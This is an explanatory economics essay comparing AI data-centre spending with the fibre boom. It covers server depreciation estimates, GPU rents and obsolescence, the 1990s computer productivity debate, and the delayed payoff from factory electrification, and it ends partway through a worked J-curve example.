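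The big technology companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years. Most now assume five or six, but they no longer all revise their estimates in the same direction.

| Company | Stated life of most servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | None listed in its accounts to June 2026 |
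| Microsoft | 6 years | None by June 2026 |

Amazon attributed its cut in estimated equipment life to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI, in a filing that Clapham (2025) quotes in *Amazon's AI Reality Check*. Meta lengthened its estimate for servers in the same month, which reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion in 2025 and added $2.59 billion to its net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta has since extended the estimated life of some non-AI servers to seven years, the business news site CTech reports.

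Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated in late 2025 that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, or half the $116 billion that Wallstreetcn gives as the current annual depreciation of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. CTech cites a forecast that the total will exceed $430 billion a year within five years, so a small error in the assumed life will soon have a much larger effect.

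Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the useful-life estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules base a server's useful life on how long the company plans to use it, so two companies can have good reasons for different estimates. A company that sells its servers after three years also has to deduct the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which reduces the yearly charge. A company whose estimate is too long eventually has to record the remaining cost, as Amazon did when it took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early.

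The last point is weaker than it looks, because the correction comes late. Suppose a company spends $60 million on servers, assumes they will last six years, and charges $10 million a year in depreciation. After three years it learns that they will last only four. US rules do not require it to correct the earlier profits, so it charges the remaining $30 million in the fourth year. The accounts are right in the end, but by then investors have relied for three years on annual profits that were $5 million too high. Cooper himself considers this treatment one of two real problems with depreciation. The other is that US rules, unlike international ones, let companies apply one life to a whole asset even if some expensive parts wear out sooner.

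### Whether old chips are still worth running

AI chips seldom wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after launch. Many individual chips were used for less time, since these periods start at the launch. Failure rates are better evidence. At a US supercomputing centre, technicians had to replace only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. However, those rates are based on just six replaced cards, and the H100s had been running for less than five months.

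A more alarming figure often cited in this debate comes from Meta's training of a model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and memory interrupted the job at a rate equivalent to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli explains that the figure counts interruptions to the job, most of which a restart could fix, not discarded cards.

In the Fortune article, Brightman objects on economic grounds, arguing that AI hardware becomes obsolete much sooner than the accounts assume. He treats a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the return that investors require. This tests whether the chip was a good purchase, not when its owner should switch it off. Suppose a chip brings in $1.00 an hour, costs $0.40 an hour to run, and would need another $1.20 an hour to repay its purchase price with a return. Buying it was a mistake, but the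 owner still earns $0.60 an hour by keeping it on. Burry can therefore be wrong about accounting fraud while Brightman is right that the investment will lose money. Rajgopal similarly argues that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounts are correct or that the spending has paid off.

Resale prices would help to settle the matter, but Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts. Rents are easier to observe. In early September 2026, four years after its launch, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. This was 70% of the rent for the newer H200 and about half the rent for the B200. By late November, H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, Sing Tao Daily reported. The cloud company CoreWeave has even signed contracts to rent out A100s, which date from 2020,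 into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware.

The rents of newer chips then fell. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, relays a report that multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips became 30–40% cheaper within weeks. It attributes the drop to the new US export controls, more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. Short-term rents fell less from their November peaks, by 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200, according to another Cailian Press report.

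| Short-term rent per hour | Early September 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | +43% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.07 | +34% |

After the fall, both chips still cost far more to rent than they had in September. The market also seems to have split. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in making this claim.

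High rents during a shortage are weak evidence about how long chips will stay valuable. Bandwidth prices also seemed to be holding up in mid-2000, shortly before they collapsed. SpaceX is offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, well below the current rent, which suggests that it expects rents to fall further.

### If demand arrives five years late

The user-cost formula, which adds interest and wear and subtracts any rise in price, shows how differently a fibre route and an accelerator age. For a fibre route, suppose that interest is 8%, wear is 4%, and the cost of digging rises 2% a year. For an accelerator, suppose that interest is also 8%, wear is 5%, and the price of equal computing power falls 25% a year. For every $100 invested, a year's use costs

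fibre: $100 × (0.08 + 0.04 − 0.02) = $10

accelerator: $100 × (0.08 + 0.05 + 0.25) = $38

A server life of 5.5 years implies depreciation of about 18% a year. Companies choose 5.5 years partly because they expect better chips to appear, and the falling price of computing already covers that. Using 18% in the formula in place of the 5% would therefore count obsolescence twice and raise the yearly cost of the accelerator from $38 to $51.

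Now suppose that customers arrive five years late, and that both assets earn nothing in the meantime. With the same inputs, $100 of each is then worth

fibre: $100 × 0.96⁵ × 1.02⁵ ≈ $90

accelerator: $100 × 0.95⁵ × 0.75⁵ ≈ $18

At 8% interest, the original $100 would have grown to $147. The fibre owner is $57 short of that amount and the chip owner is $129 short. Most of the fibre owner's shortfall is missed interest, because it can still sell nearly everything it built. The chip owner missed the same interest and also lost most of its asset.

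A glut of AI chips would also benefit users for less time than the fibre glut did. Fibre buyers had cheap capacity for about ten years, and unused fibre cost almost nothing to keep. Surplus AI chips might give start-ups and researchers a few years of very cheap computing, but old chips use electricity and space that newer ones could use, so their owners would scrap some of them even if they had been free.

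Few data centre owners would leave chips idle for five years. If demand slows, they can finish the building and wait to order the chips, much as carriers laid dark fibre and put off buying lasers. This puts about a third of the full cost at risk instead of all of it. But owners no longer have that choice for racks already full of chips in late 2026, and a company that waits may lose customers to competitors. The five-year example is therefore too pessimistic for data centres still under construction, but about right for any chips that nobody wants to rent.

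### Models and skills

Trained AI models might also survive a bust. A model is a file, so it does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these would remain available even if the developer failed. Creditors could sell a bankrupt developer's private models along with its other assets.

Models become outdated even faster than chips, though. DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025, for example, left little reason to pay for older, more expensive ones. A model left unused for five years would probably be of only historical interest. The methods for making models should last longer. If better software and design account for nearly all of the fall in AI's cost, as Du found, much of what the industry has learned would survive the loss of its hardware, particularly where researchers have published it.

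Skills can also move from a failed company to a healthy one. Many of the telecom workers who lost their jobs understood networks that someone else still had to run, but some never used that knowledge again. AI engineers would face the same risk if their companies failed. Nurses, accountants and programmers who have learned to work with AI are better protected, because they can keep using it whichever developers go bankrupt. People gain these skills only by using AI, so data centres without customers do not add to them.

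## Why computers were missing from productivity growth before 1995 and visible after it

Computers added little to US productivity growth before 1995, mainly because they were a tiny share of business capital. In the late 1990s businesses bought far more of them, and the companies that made computers and chips became much more efficient. Economists broadly agree that these two changes explain a large part of the acceleration in productivity from 1995 to 2000. They disagree about how much of it came from a booming economy or better management, and about why productivity growth rose again after 2000, when spending on technology had collapsed.

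### The growth-accounting equation

Growth accounting divides growth in output per hour among capital deepening, worker skills and total factor productivity (TFP). To find the effect of computers, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, also divided capital into four types: computer hardware, software, communications equipment and everything else. Their equation is

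growth in output per hour = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + s₃k₃ + s₄k₄ + s₅q + TFP growth

Each k is the growth of one type of capital per hour worked, adjusted for quality, so a computer twice as powerful counts as twice as much capital. The s in front of it is that capital's share of all business income. The last share, s₅, is labour's, and q is the improvement in workers' skills. TFP growth is whatever remains.

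The method weights the growth of each input by its share of income. If hardware earns 1% of income, the method assumes that 10% more hardware per hour raises output per hour by 0.1%.

No company records what its computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel, who worked at the Federal Reserve, estimated those earnings from the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of owning an asset. For a personal computer in 1997, they added a normal return of 4%, depreciation of 30% and a price fall of 34% to get 68%, so $100 worth of computers had to earn $68 that year to be worth buying. They then multiplied this rate by the value of all computers in use and divided by total business income to get computers' share of income.

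The method therefore estimates the benefit of computers from their cost. It assumes that businesses invested sensibly and that every type of capital earned the same return after depreciation and price changes. If companies had bought thousands of useless computers, the estimated contribution of hardware would be just as large.

### Fast growth multiplied by a small share

Oliner and Sichel's figures show how an input can grow by 30% a year and barely affect the total. The third row of the table is the product of the first two. Their own estimates, in the last row, are slightly lower because they did the calculation separately for each year.

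| Computer hardware | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Yearly growth per hour worked | 29.7% | 16.3% | 33.8% |
| Share × growth, percentage points | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Oliner and Sichel's estimate, percentage points | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Computer hardware per hour worked grew only a little faster in 1996–99 than in 1974–90, but its contribution to productivity growth doubled, mostly because hardware's share of income had nearly doubled. If that share had stayed at 1.0%, the same hardware growth in 1996–99 would have added 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.61.

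The share rose partly because businesses put more of their investment into technology. Bosworth and Triplett (2001) found in *What's New About the New Economy?* that computers, software and other information equipment grew from 9% of business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999. The share also rose because the method assumes that each computer earns enough to justify its purchase. Computer prices began to fall faster after 1995, so each computer had to earn more per year to do so.

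### The case that there was little to explain

Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that people had expected too much of computers, which were a very small input. Computers seemed important enough to affect the economy before 1995 because the world market for information technology (IT) was growing quickly. It grew nearly twice as fast as world GDP between 1987 and 1994, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

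Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reproduces Oliner and Sichel's main figures. In 1993 computers made up 2.0% of the capital stock and earned 0.9% of income. They contributed 0.09 percentage points of the 3.42% annual output growth in the 1970s, and 0.21 points of the 2.27% annual growth from 1980 to 1992. Counting software and the work of computer staff raised the contribution to only 0.40 points for 1987–93. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers were much more profitable than other investments, as some studies of individual firms had suggested, hardware's contribution rose to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

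A rough calculation shows how unrealistic the hopes for computers were. US labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year afterwards, by the figures Triplett uses. With an income share of 0.9%, computers could have made up the missing 1.8 points only if computing power per hour worked had grown

1.8 ÷ 0.009 = 200

percentage points a year faster than it did. In other words, it would have had to more than triple every year.

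People noticed computers more than their share of the capital stock would suggest because businesses kept buying new ones. Computers accounted for about 14% of US spending on durable equipment in 1997 but lost value so quickly that the stock stayed small. They were also concentrated in offices and shops. *Does the 'New Economy' Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon, 2000) cites a study which found that trade, finance and other services used about 77% of them.

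Computers' small share explains why they had not raised growth much, but not why growth had slowed. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from 1.9% a year before 1973 to 0.2% afterwards, and Triplett thinks TFP is what Solow had in mind. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". Oliner and Sichel did not try to explain the slowdown.

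The argument also explains little about industries where computers were a substantial input. Triplett cites a study by Kevin Stiroh, which found that industries using more computers raised their output per hour, but only as much as one would expect from the extra capital, so their TFP did not grow faster. The output of banks and insurers is hard to define, so the statistics may have missed some of their improvement, and part of the paradox may have been a measurement problem after all.

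### What changed after 1995

In *Raising the Speed Limit*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) stress the difference between two ways information technology can raise national productivity. If a chip factory produces more computing power from the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity (TFP) rises, and so does the country's. If a bank buys the cheaper computers, its workers produce more per hour because they have more capital, which is capital deepening rather than TFP growth. The bank's TFP rises only if the computers add more to its output than their cost would suggest, for example by leading to better ways of working.

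Both effects grew in the late 1990s, as Oliner and Sichel's estimates show.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT capital per hour | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Worker skills | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TFP in everything else | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

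Growth in output per hour rose by 1.05 percentage points between the early and late 1990s. Greater use of IT capital accounted for 0.46 points of the increase and more efficient production of computers and their chips for another 0.26, together about two-thirds. Faster TFP growth in the rest of business was also important, and included a small amount from chips used in products other than computers.

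Computer and chip makers could contribute so much because their own productivity was growing very fast. Chips were only 0.9% of business output in 1996–99, but Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in chipmaking grew 45% a year, which added 0.41 percentage points to national TFP growth. They inferred the 45% from prices. If chips get much cheaper while the wages and materials needed to make them do not, manufacturers must be producing more from the same inputs, or they would go out of business.

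Prices can also fall because companies accept smaller profits. Ana Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel found that chip makers' markups over cost narrowed from 1995 to 2001, so some of the apparent gain in chip-making efficiency was a change in profits. Oliner and Sichel had earlier considered this explanation unlikely because Intel's profit margin averaged 25% in 1996–99, up from 20% in 1990–95.

Jorgenson and Stiroh reached similar conclusions about 1995–98 but found smaller contributions from computers. Capital deepening added 0.49 percentage points to the acceleration and TFP added 0.63, while slower improvement in worker skills subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that made IT. Finance and other services still lagged, despite using IT heavily.

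Estimates of what computers contributed vary more than this agreement suggests. Oliner and Sichel compared their own estimate with three others.

| Study | Period | Contribution of computer hardware to output growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whelan | 1996–98 | 0.82 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–98 | 0.58 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1996–98 | 0.36 |
| Kiley | 1985–98 | −0.27 |

Karl Whelan assumed that old computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them, which makes his estimate of the computer stock about a third larger. Jorgenson and Stiroh measured a broader economy, including the value of living in one's own home, so business computers were a smaller part of it. They also assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful. Michael Kiley's result is negative because he subtracted the output companies lose to disruption when they install new computers. In his model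 this loss disappears once the investment boom ends. Oliner and Sichel objected that old computer systems also need constant support, so most of the loss would remain. In three of the four studies, hardware still contributed roughly twice as much to growth after 1995 as before.

### Whether the boom itself raised productivity

Robert Gordon, the most prominent sceptic, argued that some of the productivity gain would disappear when growth returned to normal. Companies don't hire and fire in exact proportion to sales, so when business suddenly improves, existing workers are busier and output per hour rises for a while. The US economy was growing faster in the late 1990s than it could sustain, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.2%.

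Gordon estimates that hours worked rise by about 0.75% for every 1% that output rises above its trend, so output per hour rises by about 0.25%. Output per hour also rises temporarily because companies delay hiring. Gordon used both effects to work out how much of the acceleration in productivity growth between 1972–95 and the four years to the end of 1999 was temporary.

| Part of the acceleration | Percentage points a year |
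|---|---|
| Temporary effect of the boom | 0.54 |
| Changes in price measurement and worker skills | 0.19 |
| Computers per hour worked | 0.33 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.35 |

This leaves nothing for faster TFP growth in the rest of the economy. Gordon found even less improvement when he excluded all makers of durable goods, such as machinery, cars and electronics, which produced about 12% of private business output. In the other 88%, underlying growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 points after the same adjustments, much less than the extra computers alone should have added, and underlying TFP growth had slowed. Gordon thought Solow's paradox still held in the parts of the economy that owned most of the computers.

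These figures depend on an estimate of how fast the economy could have grown without overheating. Gordon assumed that unemployment could stay at 5.0% without raising inflation. Assuming 4.5% instead would move 0.11 points from the temporary effect to the lasting one. The estimates also rose quickly as new data arrived. Gordon's first version, from June 1999, found that underlying productivity growth had risen by about 0.3 points, all of it from computer manufacturing. According to Oliner and Sichel, revised and newer data raised this to about 0.5 points. By the end of 2000 the estimate was 0.81 points. A sceptic in 1999 could therefore have rejected most of a lasting acceleration because it had not yet appeared in the data.

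The timing was also unusual for a temporary gain. Productivity normally jumps at the start of a recovery, when companies have idle workers and machines, but this acceleration began more than four years after the 1990–91 recession. *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (Gordon and Sayed, 2024) describes productivity growth as rising and falling with the economy from 1950 to 1985, but not from 1986 to 2006. Gordon's earlier adjustment relied on a relationship estimated from 1954 to 1999, mostly before that change. If productivity no longer followed the business cycle in the 1990s, the 0.54 points were probably not temporary.

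### Which industries improved

If using computers raised productivity, productivity growth should have accelerated most in the industries that used them most. In 2000, neither Jorgenson and Stiroh nor Gordon found this pattern. Two years later, Stiroh found it in newer data that covered the whole boom. Productivity growth accelerated much more in industries that were already heavy users of IT in 1995 than in the others. Nearly all the national acceleration came from industries that made IT or used it intensively.

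In *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector* (2004), Triplett and Bosworth found that productivity had accelerated in most service industries after 1995, which contradicts Gordon's claim that the improvement was confined to durable goods. But they attributed less of the acceleration to IT than Stiroh did, because service companies had been buying computers for years and had already gained from them before 1995. The biggest change was in the companies' total factor productivity (TFP).

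McKinsey's *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001) put even less emphasis on IT. It found that six of 59 sectors accounted for almost all of the acceleration in productivity: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecom, computer manufacturing, and semiconductors. In retail, McKinsey gave much of the credit to Wal-Mart, whose large stores and efficient logistics forced competitors to copy it or lose customers. Hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on IT, but their productivity growth did not pick up. McKinsey concluded that competition and better management were the main causes, and that IT helped where companies used it to change their core business.

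Stiroh's and McKinsey's findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Retailers, wholesalers and securities firms used IT heavily and also competed fiercely. Wal-Mart could not have managed its supplies so closely without computers, but its rivals could buy the same computers and still fall behind. A statistical link between IT and productivity does not show how much of the gain came from the equipment and how much from companies' ability to use it well. The evidence from hotels and banks suggests that equipment alone was not enough to raise productivity.

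Sceptics found more support in manufacturing. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) compared US factories that invested heavily in IT with those that did not. Excluding computer makers, they found that the heavy investors had at most a limited productivity advantage, which did not grow after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output fell and employment fell even faster. If computers had been making these industries more competitive, lower costs should have helped them sell more.

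The result is a serious reason for caution about long-term gains, but it doesn't overturn the industry evidence from the late 1990s. Most of that evidence concerns shops, wholesalers and finance, which the study did not cover. Factories can also shrink for other reasons, such as cheaper imports. Acemoglu and colleagues contradict the part of Gordon's account in which the technology boom spread from computer makers to other durable manufacturers.

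### What happened after 2000

Productivity growth rose after the crash, even though there was a recession in 2001 and companies cut their spending on computers. Output per hour grew about 2.5% a year in 1995–2000 and more than 2.8% a year in 2000–06, according to *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007). Growth should have fallen back in the recession if the boom had caused the earlier acceleration, or at least slowed when companies spent less on computers if cheap computers had caused it.

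Oliner and colleagues tested Gordon's explanation, using the length of the working week to estimate how hard companies were working their employees and machines. Companies did work them harder in the late 1990s, which raised measured TFP. But the disruption of installing so much new equipment lowered it by a similar amount, so together the two effects explained none of the acceleration. Gordon was probably right that the boom raised measured TFP, but he was wrong to leave out the disruption.

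The simplest explanation based on IT also failed after 2000. Oliner and colleagues still credited IT with more than all of the 1995–2000 acceleration in productivity, counting both its use and its production. But after 2000 both contributions fell sharply while productivity growth increased. TFP growth outside the IT industries made up the difference, adding about three-quarters of a percentage point more than before.

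Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh reached similar conclusions in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2007). The version they published in 2008 gives these figures.

| Percentage points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT capital per hour | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| TFP in everything else | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
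| Other capital and worker skills | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |

Jorgenson and colleagues attribute 59% of growth in output per hour to IT in 1995–2000 and 38% in 2000–06. In their estimates, growth slows slightly after 2000 instead of rising as it does in the other team's, mainly because Jorgenson and colleagues include housing and consumer durables in the economy. Both teams find that IT became less important after 2000 and that the rest of the economy did better.

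Supporters of IT argued that equipment bought in the 1990s could have raised TFP after 2000 if companies needed years to reorganise around new computers. When Oliner and colleagues counted spending on reorganisation and other intangible capital, they found stronger productivity growth in the late 1990s and a smaller rise in TFP growth after 2000, which left less of a delayed gain to explain. In the industry data, IT capital was linked to productivity gains in the 1990s, but they found no sign of such a link after 2000.

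Oliner and colleagues did find that industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years. This fits another of Gordon's arguments, that companies under pressure had cut costs and jobs. A company can usually do that only once, so the researchers did not expect such gains to continue. They also found that workers and materials had moved between industries in ways that raised productivity, as Bosworth and Triplett had noticed.

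McKinsey's view fits this period better than either side's late 1990s position, because pressure from competitors can raise productivity even when companies are buying less equipment. It is also the hardest view to test, since the national accounts don't measure competition or good management separately and their effects end up in total factor productivity.

The acceleration lasted about ten years. Productivity growth slowed around 2004 or 2005, before the financial crisis. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues estimated that it would average about 2¼% a year in future, but thought anything from 1¼% to 3¼% was possible. Gordon and Sayed found that growth in 2010–19 was the slowest of any decade in US history. Gordon had wrongly denied that there was a broad acceleration in the 1990s, but he was right to doubt that it had begun a new golden age.

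### Did the new fibre cause the acceleration?

The new long-distance networks are unlikely to have caused the acceleration in productivity, which began in about 1995, before carriers built most of them. US fibre routes more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, which implies that four-fifths of the 2001 total was added in those four years.

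Spending on communications equipment shows a similar delay. According to Doms, it grew 11% in 1999 and 28.6% in 2000, then fell 21.1% in 2001.

| Period | Output per hour | Spending on communications equipment | Long-distance fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 | Slow growth | +7.2% a year | Older networks, mostly lit at the largest carriers |
| 1995–2000 | Faster growth | +15.5% a year | Most new routes built after 1996 |
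| 2000–03 | Faster still | −6.4% a year | Little new building; about 10% of strands lit in 2003 |
| From about 2005 | Slower growth | Not compared here | Networks gradually filled |

If laying fibre had driven productivity, growth should have peaked during or after the main construction boom and continued as traffic filled the cables. Productivity did grow fastest in 2001–03, which partly fits, but growth slowed in the mid-2000s while carriers were putting more and more of their fibre into use.

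Oliner and Sichel's figures also suggest that telecom played a small role. Communications equipment in all industries contributed 0.05 points a year to growth in output per hour in 1991–95 and 0.10 points in 1996–99. The contribution of all capital other than IT, which includes buildings, cable routes and machinery, rose by 0.04 points. Even if telecom caused both increases, it would account for only 0.09 points of the 1.05-point acceleration. The 0.09 could be too low, because the official price indexes probably missed some of the improvement in communications equipment.

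Communications still mattered, because computers became more useful when companies connected them to one another. The web spread quickly in 1995 and 1996, but largely over networks that already existed, and new equipment could send much more data down the old fiber strands. The timing is therefore evidence against the new routes as a cause of the acceleration, but not against the internet.

The case for fibre is stronger after 2000. The cost of leasing a long-distance circuit collapsed between 2000 and 2002, around the time when productivity growth was fastest. A retailer with stores in every state could then afford to send far more data between them. The lack of a link between IT capital and productivity after 2000 doesn't rule out an effect from cheaper circuits, because a leased circuit would not appear in the IT capital of the company leasing it. But much else changed in those two years,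 including the recession and the wave of cost-cutting, and nobody has separated the effect of cheaper bandwidth from the effects of those other changes.

The later slowdown in productivity growth does not show that the fibre was useless. A cable that carries twice as much useful traffic as last year can add to growth this year. If traffic then stays at that level, the cable remains as valuable but adds nothing more to growth. Productivity growth could also have slowed for unrelated reasons, such as slower progress in making computers, even while the networks were becoming more useful.

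Growth accounting can't settle the question, because it counts an idle cable as a productive one. The effect would also be too small to see. Suppose that the routes added between 1996 and 2000 cost $57 billion, five times the rough estimate based on Kraushaar's rule, and that once the fibre was busy it produced a generous 20% of its cost each year:

$57 billion × 0.20 ≈ $11.4 billion a year

This is 0.09% of US GDP in 2005 (about $13 trillion). If the networks took ten years to fill, they would have added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth. Even if the gains to customers were ten times as large, the total would have been about 0.1 points a year. National productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year, so it would look almost the same whether the fibre was a great success or a complete waste.

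## Why new technology pays off late

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David suggested that computers were following the same path, and that a major new technology raises productivity only after companies have reorganised their work around it. Other economists later added that official statistics miss most of the cost of reorganising, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high afterwards. Optimists about AI now make the same argument. They may be right, but the argument needs a clear test, because without one people could use it to excuse any technology that disappoints.

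### How factories changed from steam to electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned even when only a few machines were working, and friction wasted a lot of power. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Factories often had several storeys because stacking the floors kept the shafts short.

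Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work unchanged. Later they used several smaller motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. A worker could then stop one machine without affecting the others, and owners could arrange machines in the order the work required. They could also build cheaper single-storey factories, with better light and space overhead for cranes.

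*The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) dates commercial electric lighting to 1879, the spread of unit drive to the 1900s, and the transformation of factories to the 1920s. Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery around 1900 (Devine, 1983). Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* show how long the change took.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Share of motor power running on purchased electricity | Horsepower per 100 production workers |
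|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 37% | 207 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 288 |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% | 333 |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% | 491 |

For about three decades before the 1920s, manufacturing productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year, as David and Wright report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

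David explained the delay mainly by the cost of abandoning old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to replace it just to save on belts, so the new layouts appeared mostly in new buildings. Utilities also had to make electricity cheap and reliable enough for factories to buy, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. David found that the growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s.

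### How far the comparison with computers holds

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology: many industries use it, and its full benefits come only after further inventions and reorganisation. Computers fit that description too, and productivity growth accelerated five years after David's article. But it slowed again after about ten years, and one earlier case is weak evidence for a general rule.

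One important difference is that computers became cheaper far faster than electricity ever did, and companies replace them every few years. The main obstacle in David's account, a durable building designed for the old technology, therefore hardly applied to offices. Their obstacle was durable habits, such as job descriptions, approval procedures and ways of keeping records. Those can last as long as a building, but it is much harder to show that they held productivity back. Robert Gordon made the related objection that businesses had adopted many of the most valuable uses of computers long before 1995.

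Electricity may also have contributed less to the productivity growth of the 1920s than the timing suggests. David and Wright stressed elsewhere that mass immigration ended with the First World War and that wages jumped, which gave factory owners a new reason to save labour. If so, part of the forty-year delay occurred because labour was still cheap, and had little to do with learning how to use motors.

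The length of the delay also depends on where the count begins. For electricity, Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, starts with Michael Faraday's experiments in the 1830s and gets almost a century. Starting with the first factory motors gives about forty years. Daly traces AI to the 1940s and 1950s, which would make its gains overdue if the expected delay is forty years, but not if it is a century. Someone who counts from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 can say that AI has barely begun. So we can't use the history of electricity to predict when AI will pay off. That history is more useful as an account of what companies had to change.

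### Companies that bought computers

If reorganisation takes years, companies that buy computers should gain more after several years than after one. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994. They compared each company's growth in computer capital with its growth in output over periods of one to seven years, after allowing for its other capital and its labour.

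Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Growth accounting assumes this, so the one-year contribution has no effect on total factor productivity (TFP). Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large, and the excess over their cost would appear as TFP growth.

Part of that pattern could be a statistical illusion. Records of a company's computers contain errors, which can hide a real change over one year but matter less over seven. The effect would then look smaller over the shorter period even if the true effect were the same. Well-run companies may also buy more computers and grow faster for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested for both problems and judged that they could not explain the whole difference.

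*Beyond computation* (2000), by the same two economists, estimates that official figures may understate the capital associated with computers by a factor of five or more. The missing capital is intangible, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, training and redesigned ways of working. A company that spends $1 million on computers and $4 million of staff time on learning to use them should expect a return on $5 million, so a fivefold effect doesn't mean that the computers were a bargain.

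In *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (2003), Susanto Basu, John Fernald, Nicholas Oulton and Sylaja Srinivasan asked why productivity accelerated after 1995 in the United States but not in Britain, where companies were also buying computers rapidly. In the United States, total factor productivity (TFP) growth increased most in industries that had built up their computer and communications equipment in the 1980s and early 1990s. Among industries with similar past investment, those adding such equipment fastest in the late 1990s had slower TFP growth. This fits the idea that installing equipment disrupts work at first and helps later.

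The British figures fitted the theory less well. Industries whose investment grew faster did have slower TFP growth, but investment from earlier years made no clear difference. Basu and colleagues suggested that Britain had started its computer boom later and was still reorganising. In that case Britain should have had its own acceleration in the following decade, but it had nothing comparable to the American one before the financial crisis of 2008, after which its productivity growth nearly stopped.

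### An asset that nobody counts

*The Productivity J-Curve* turns these ideas into a method for correcting the statistics. In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a company that moves its sales online. Its staff produce fewer goods while they write the software and teach customers to order through it. This work creates something valuable that does not appear in the company's accounts.

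An imaginary company's staff can make 100 units a year. In the second year they spend a fifth of their time redesigning how they work, which reduces output by 20 units. The redesign earns a 10% return and its benefits last one year, so it adds 22 units in the third year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 80 | 122 |
| Uncounted asset built, in units | 0 | 20 | 0 |
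| Contribution of the asset to sales | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 80 | 122 |
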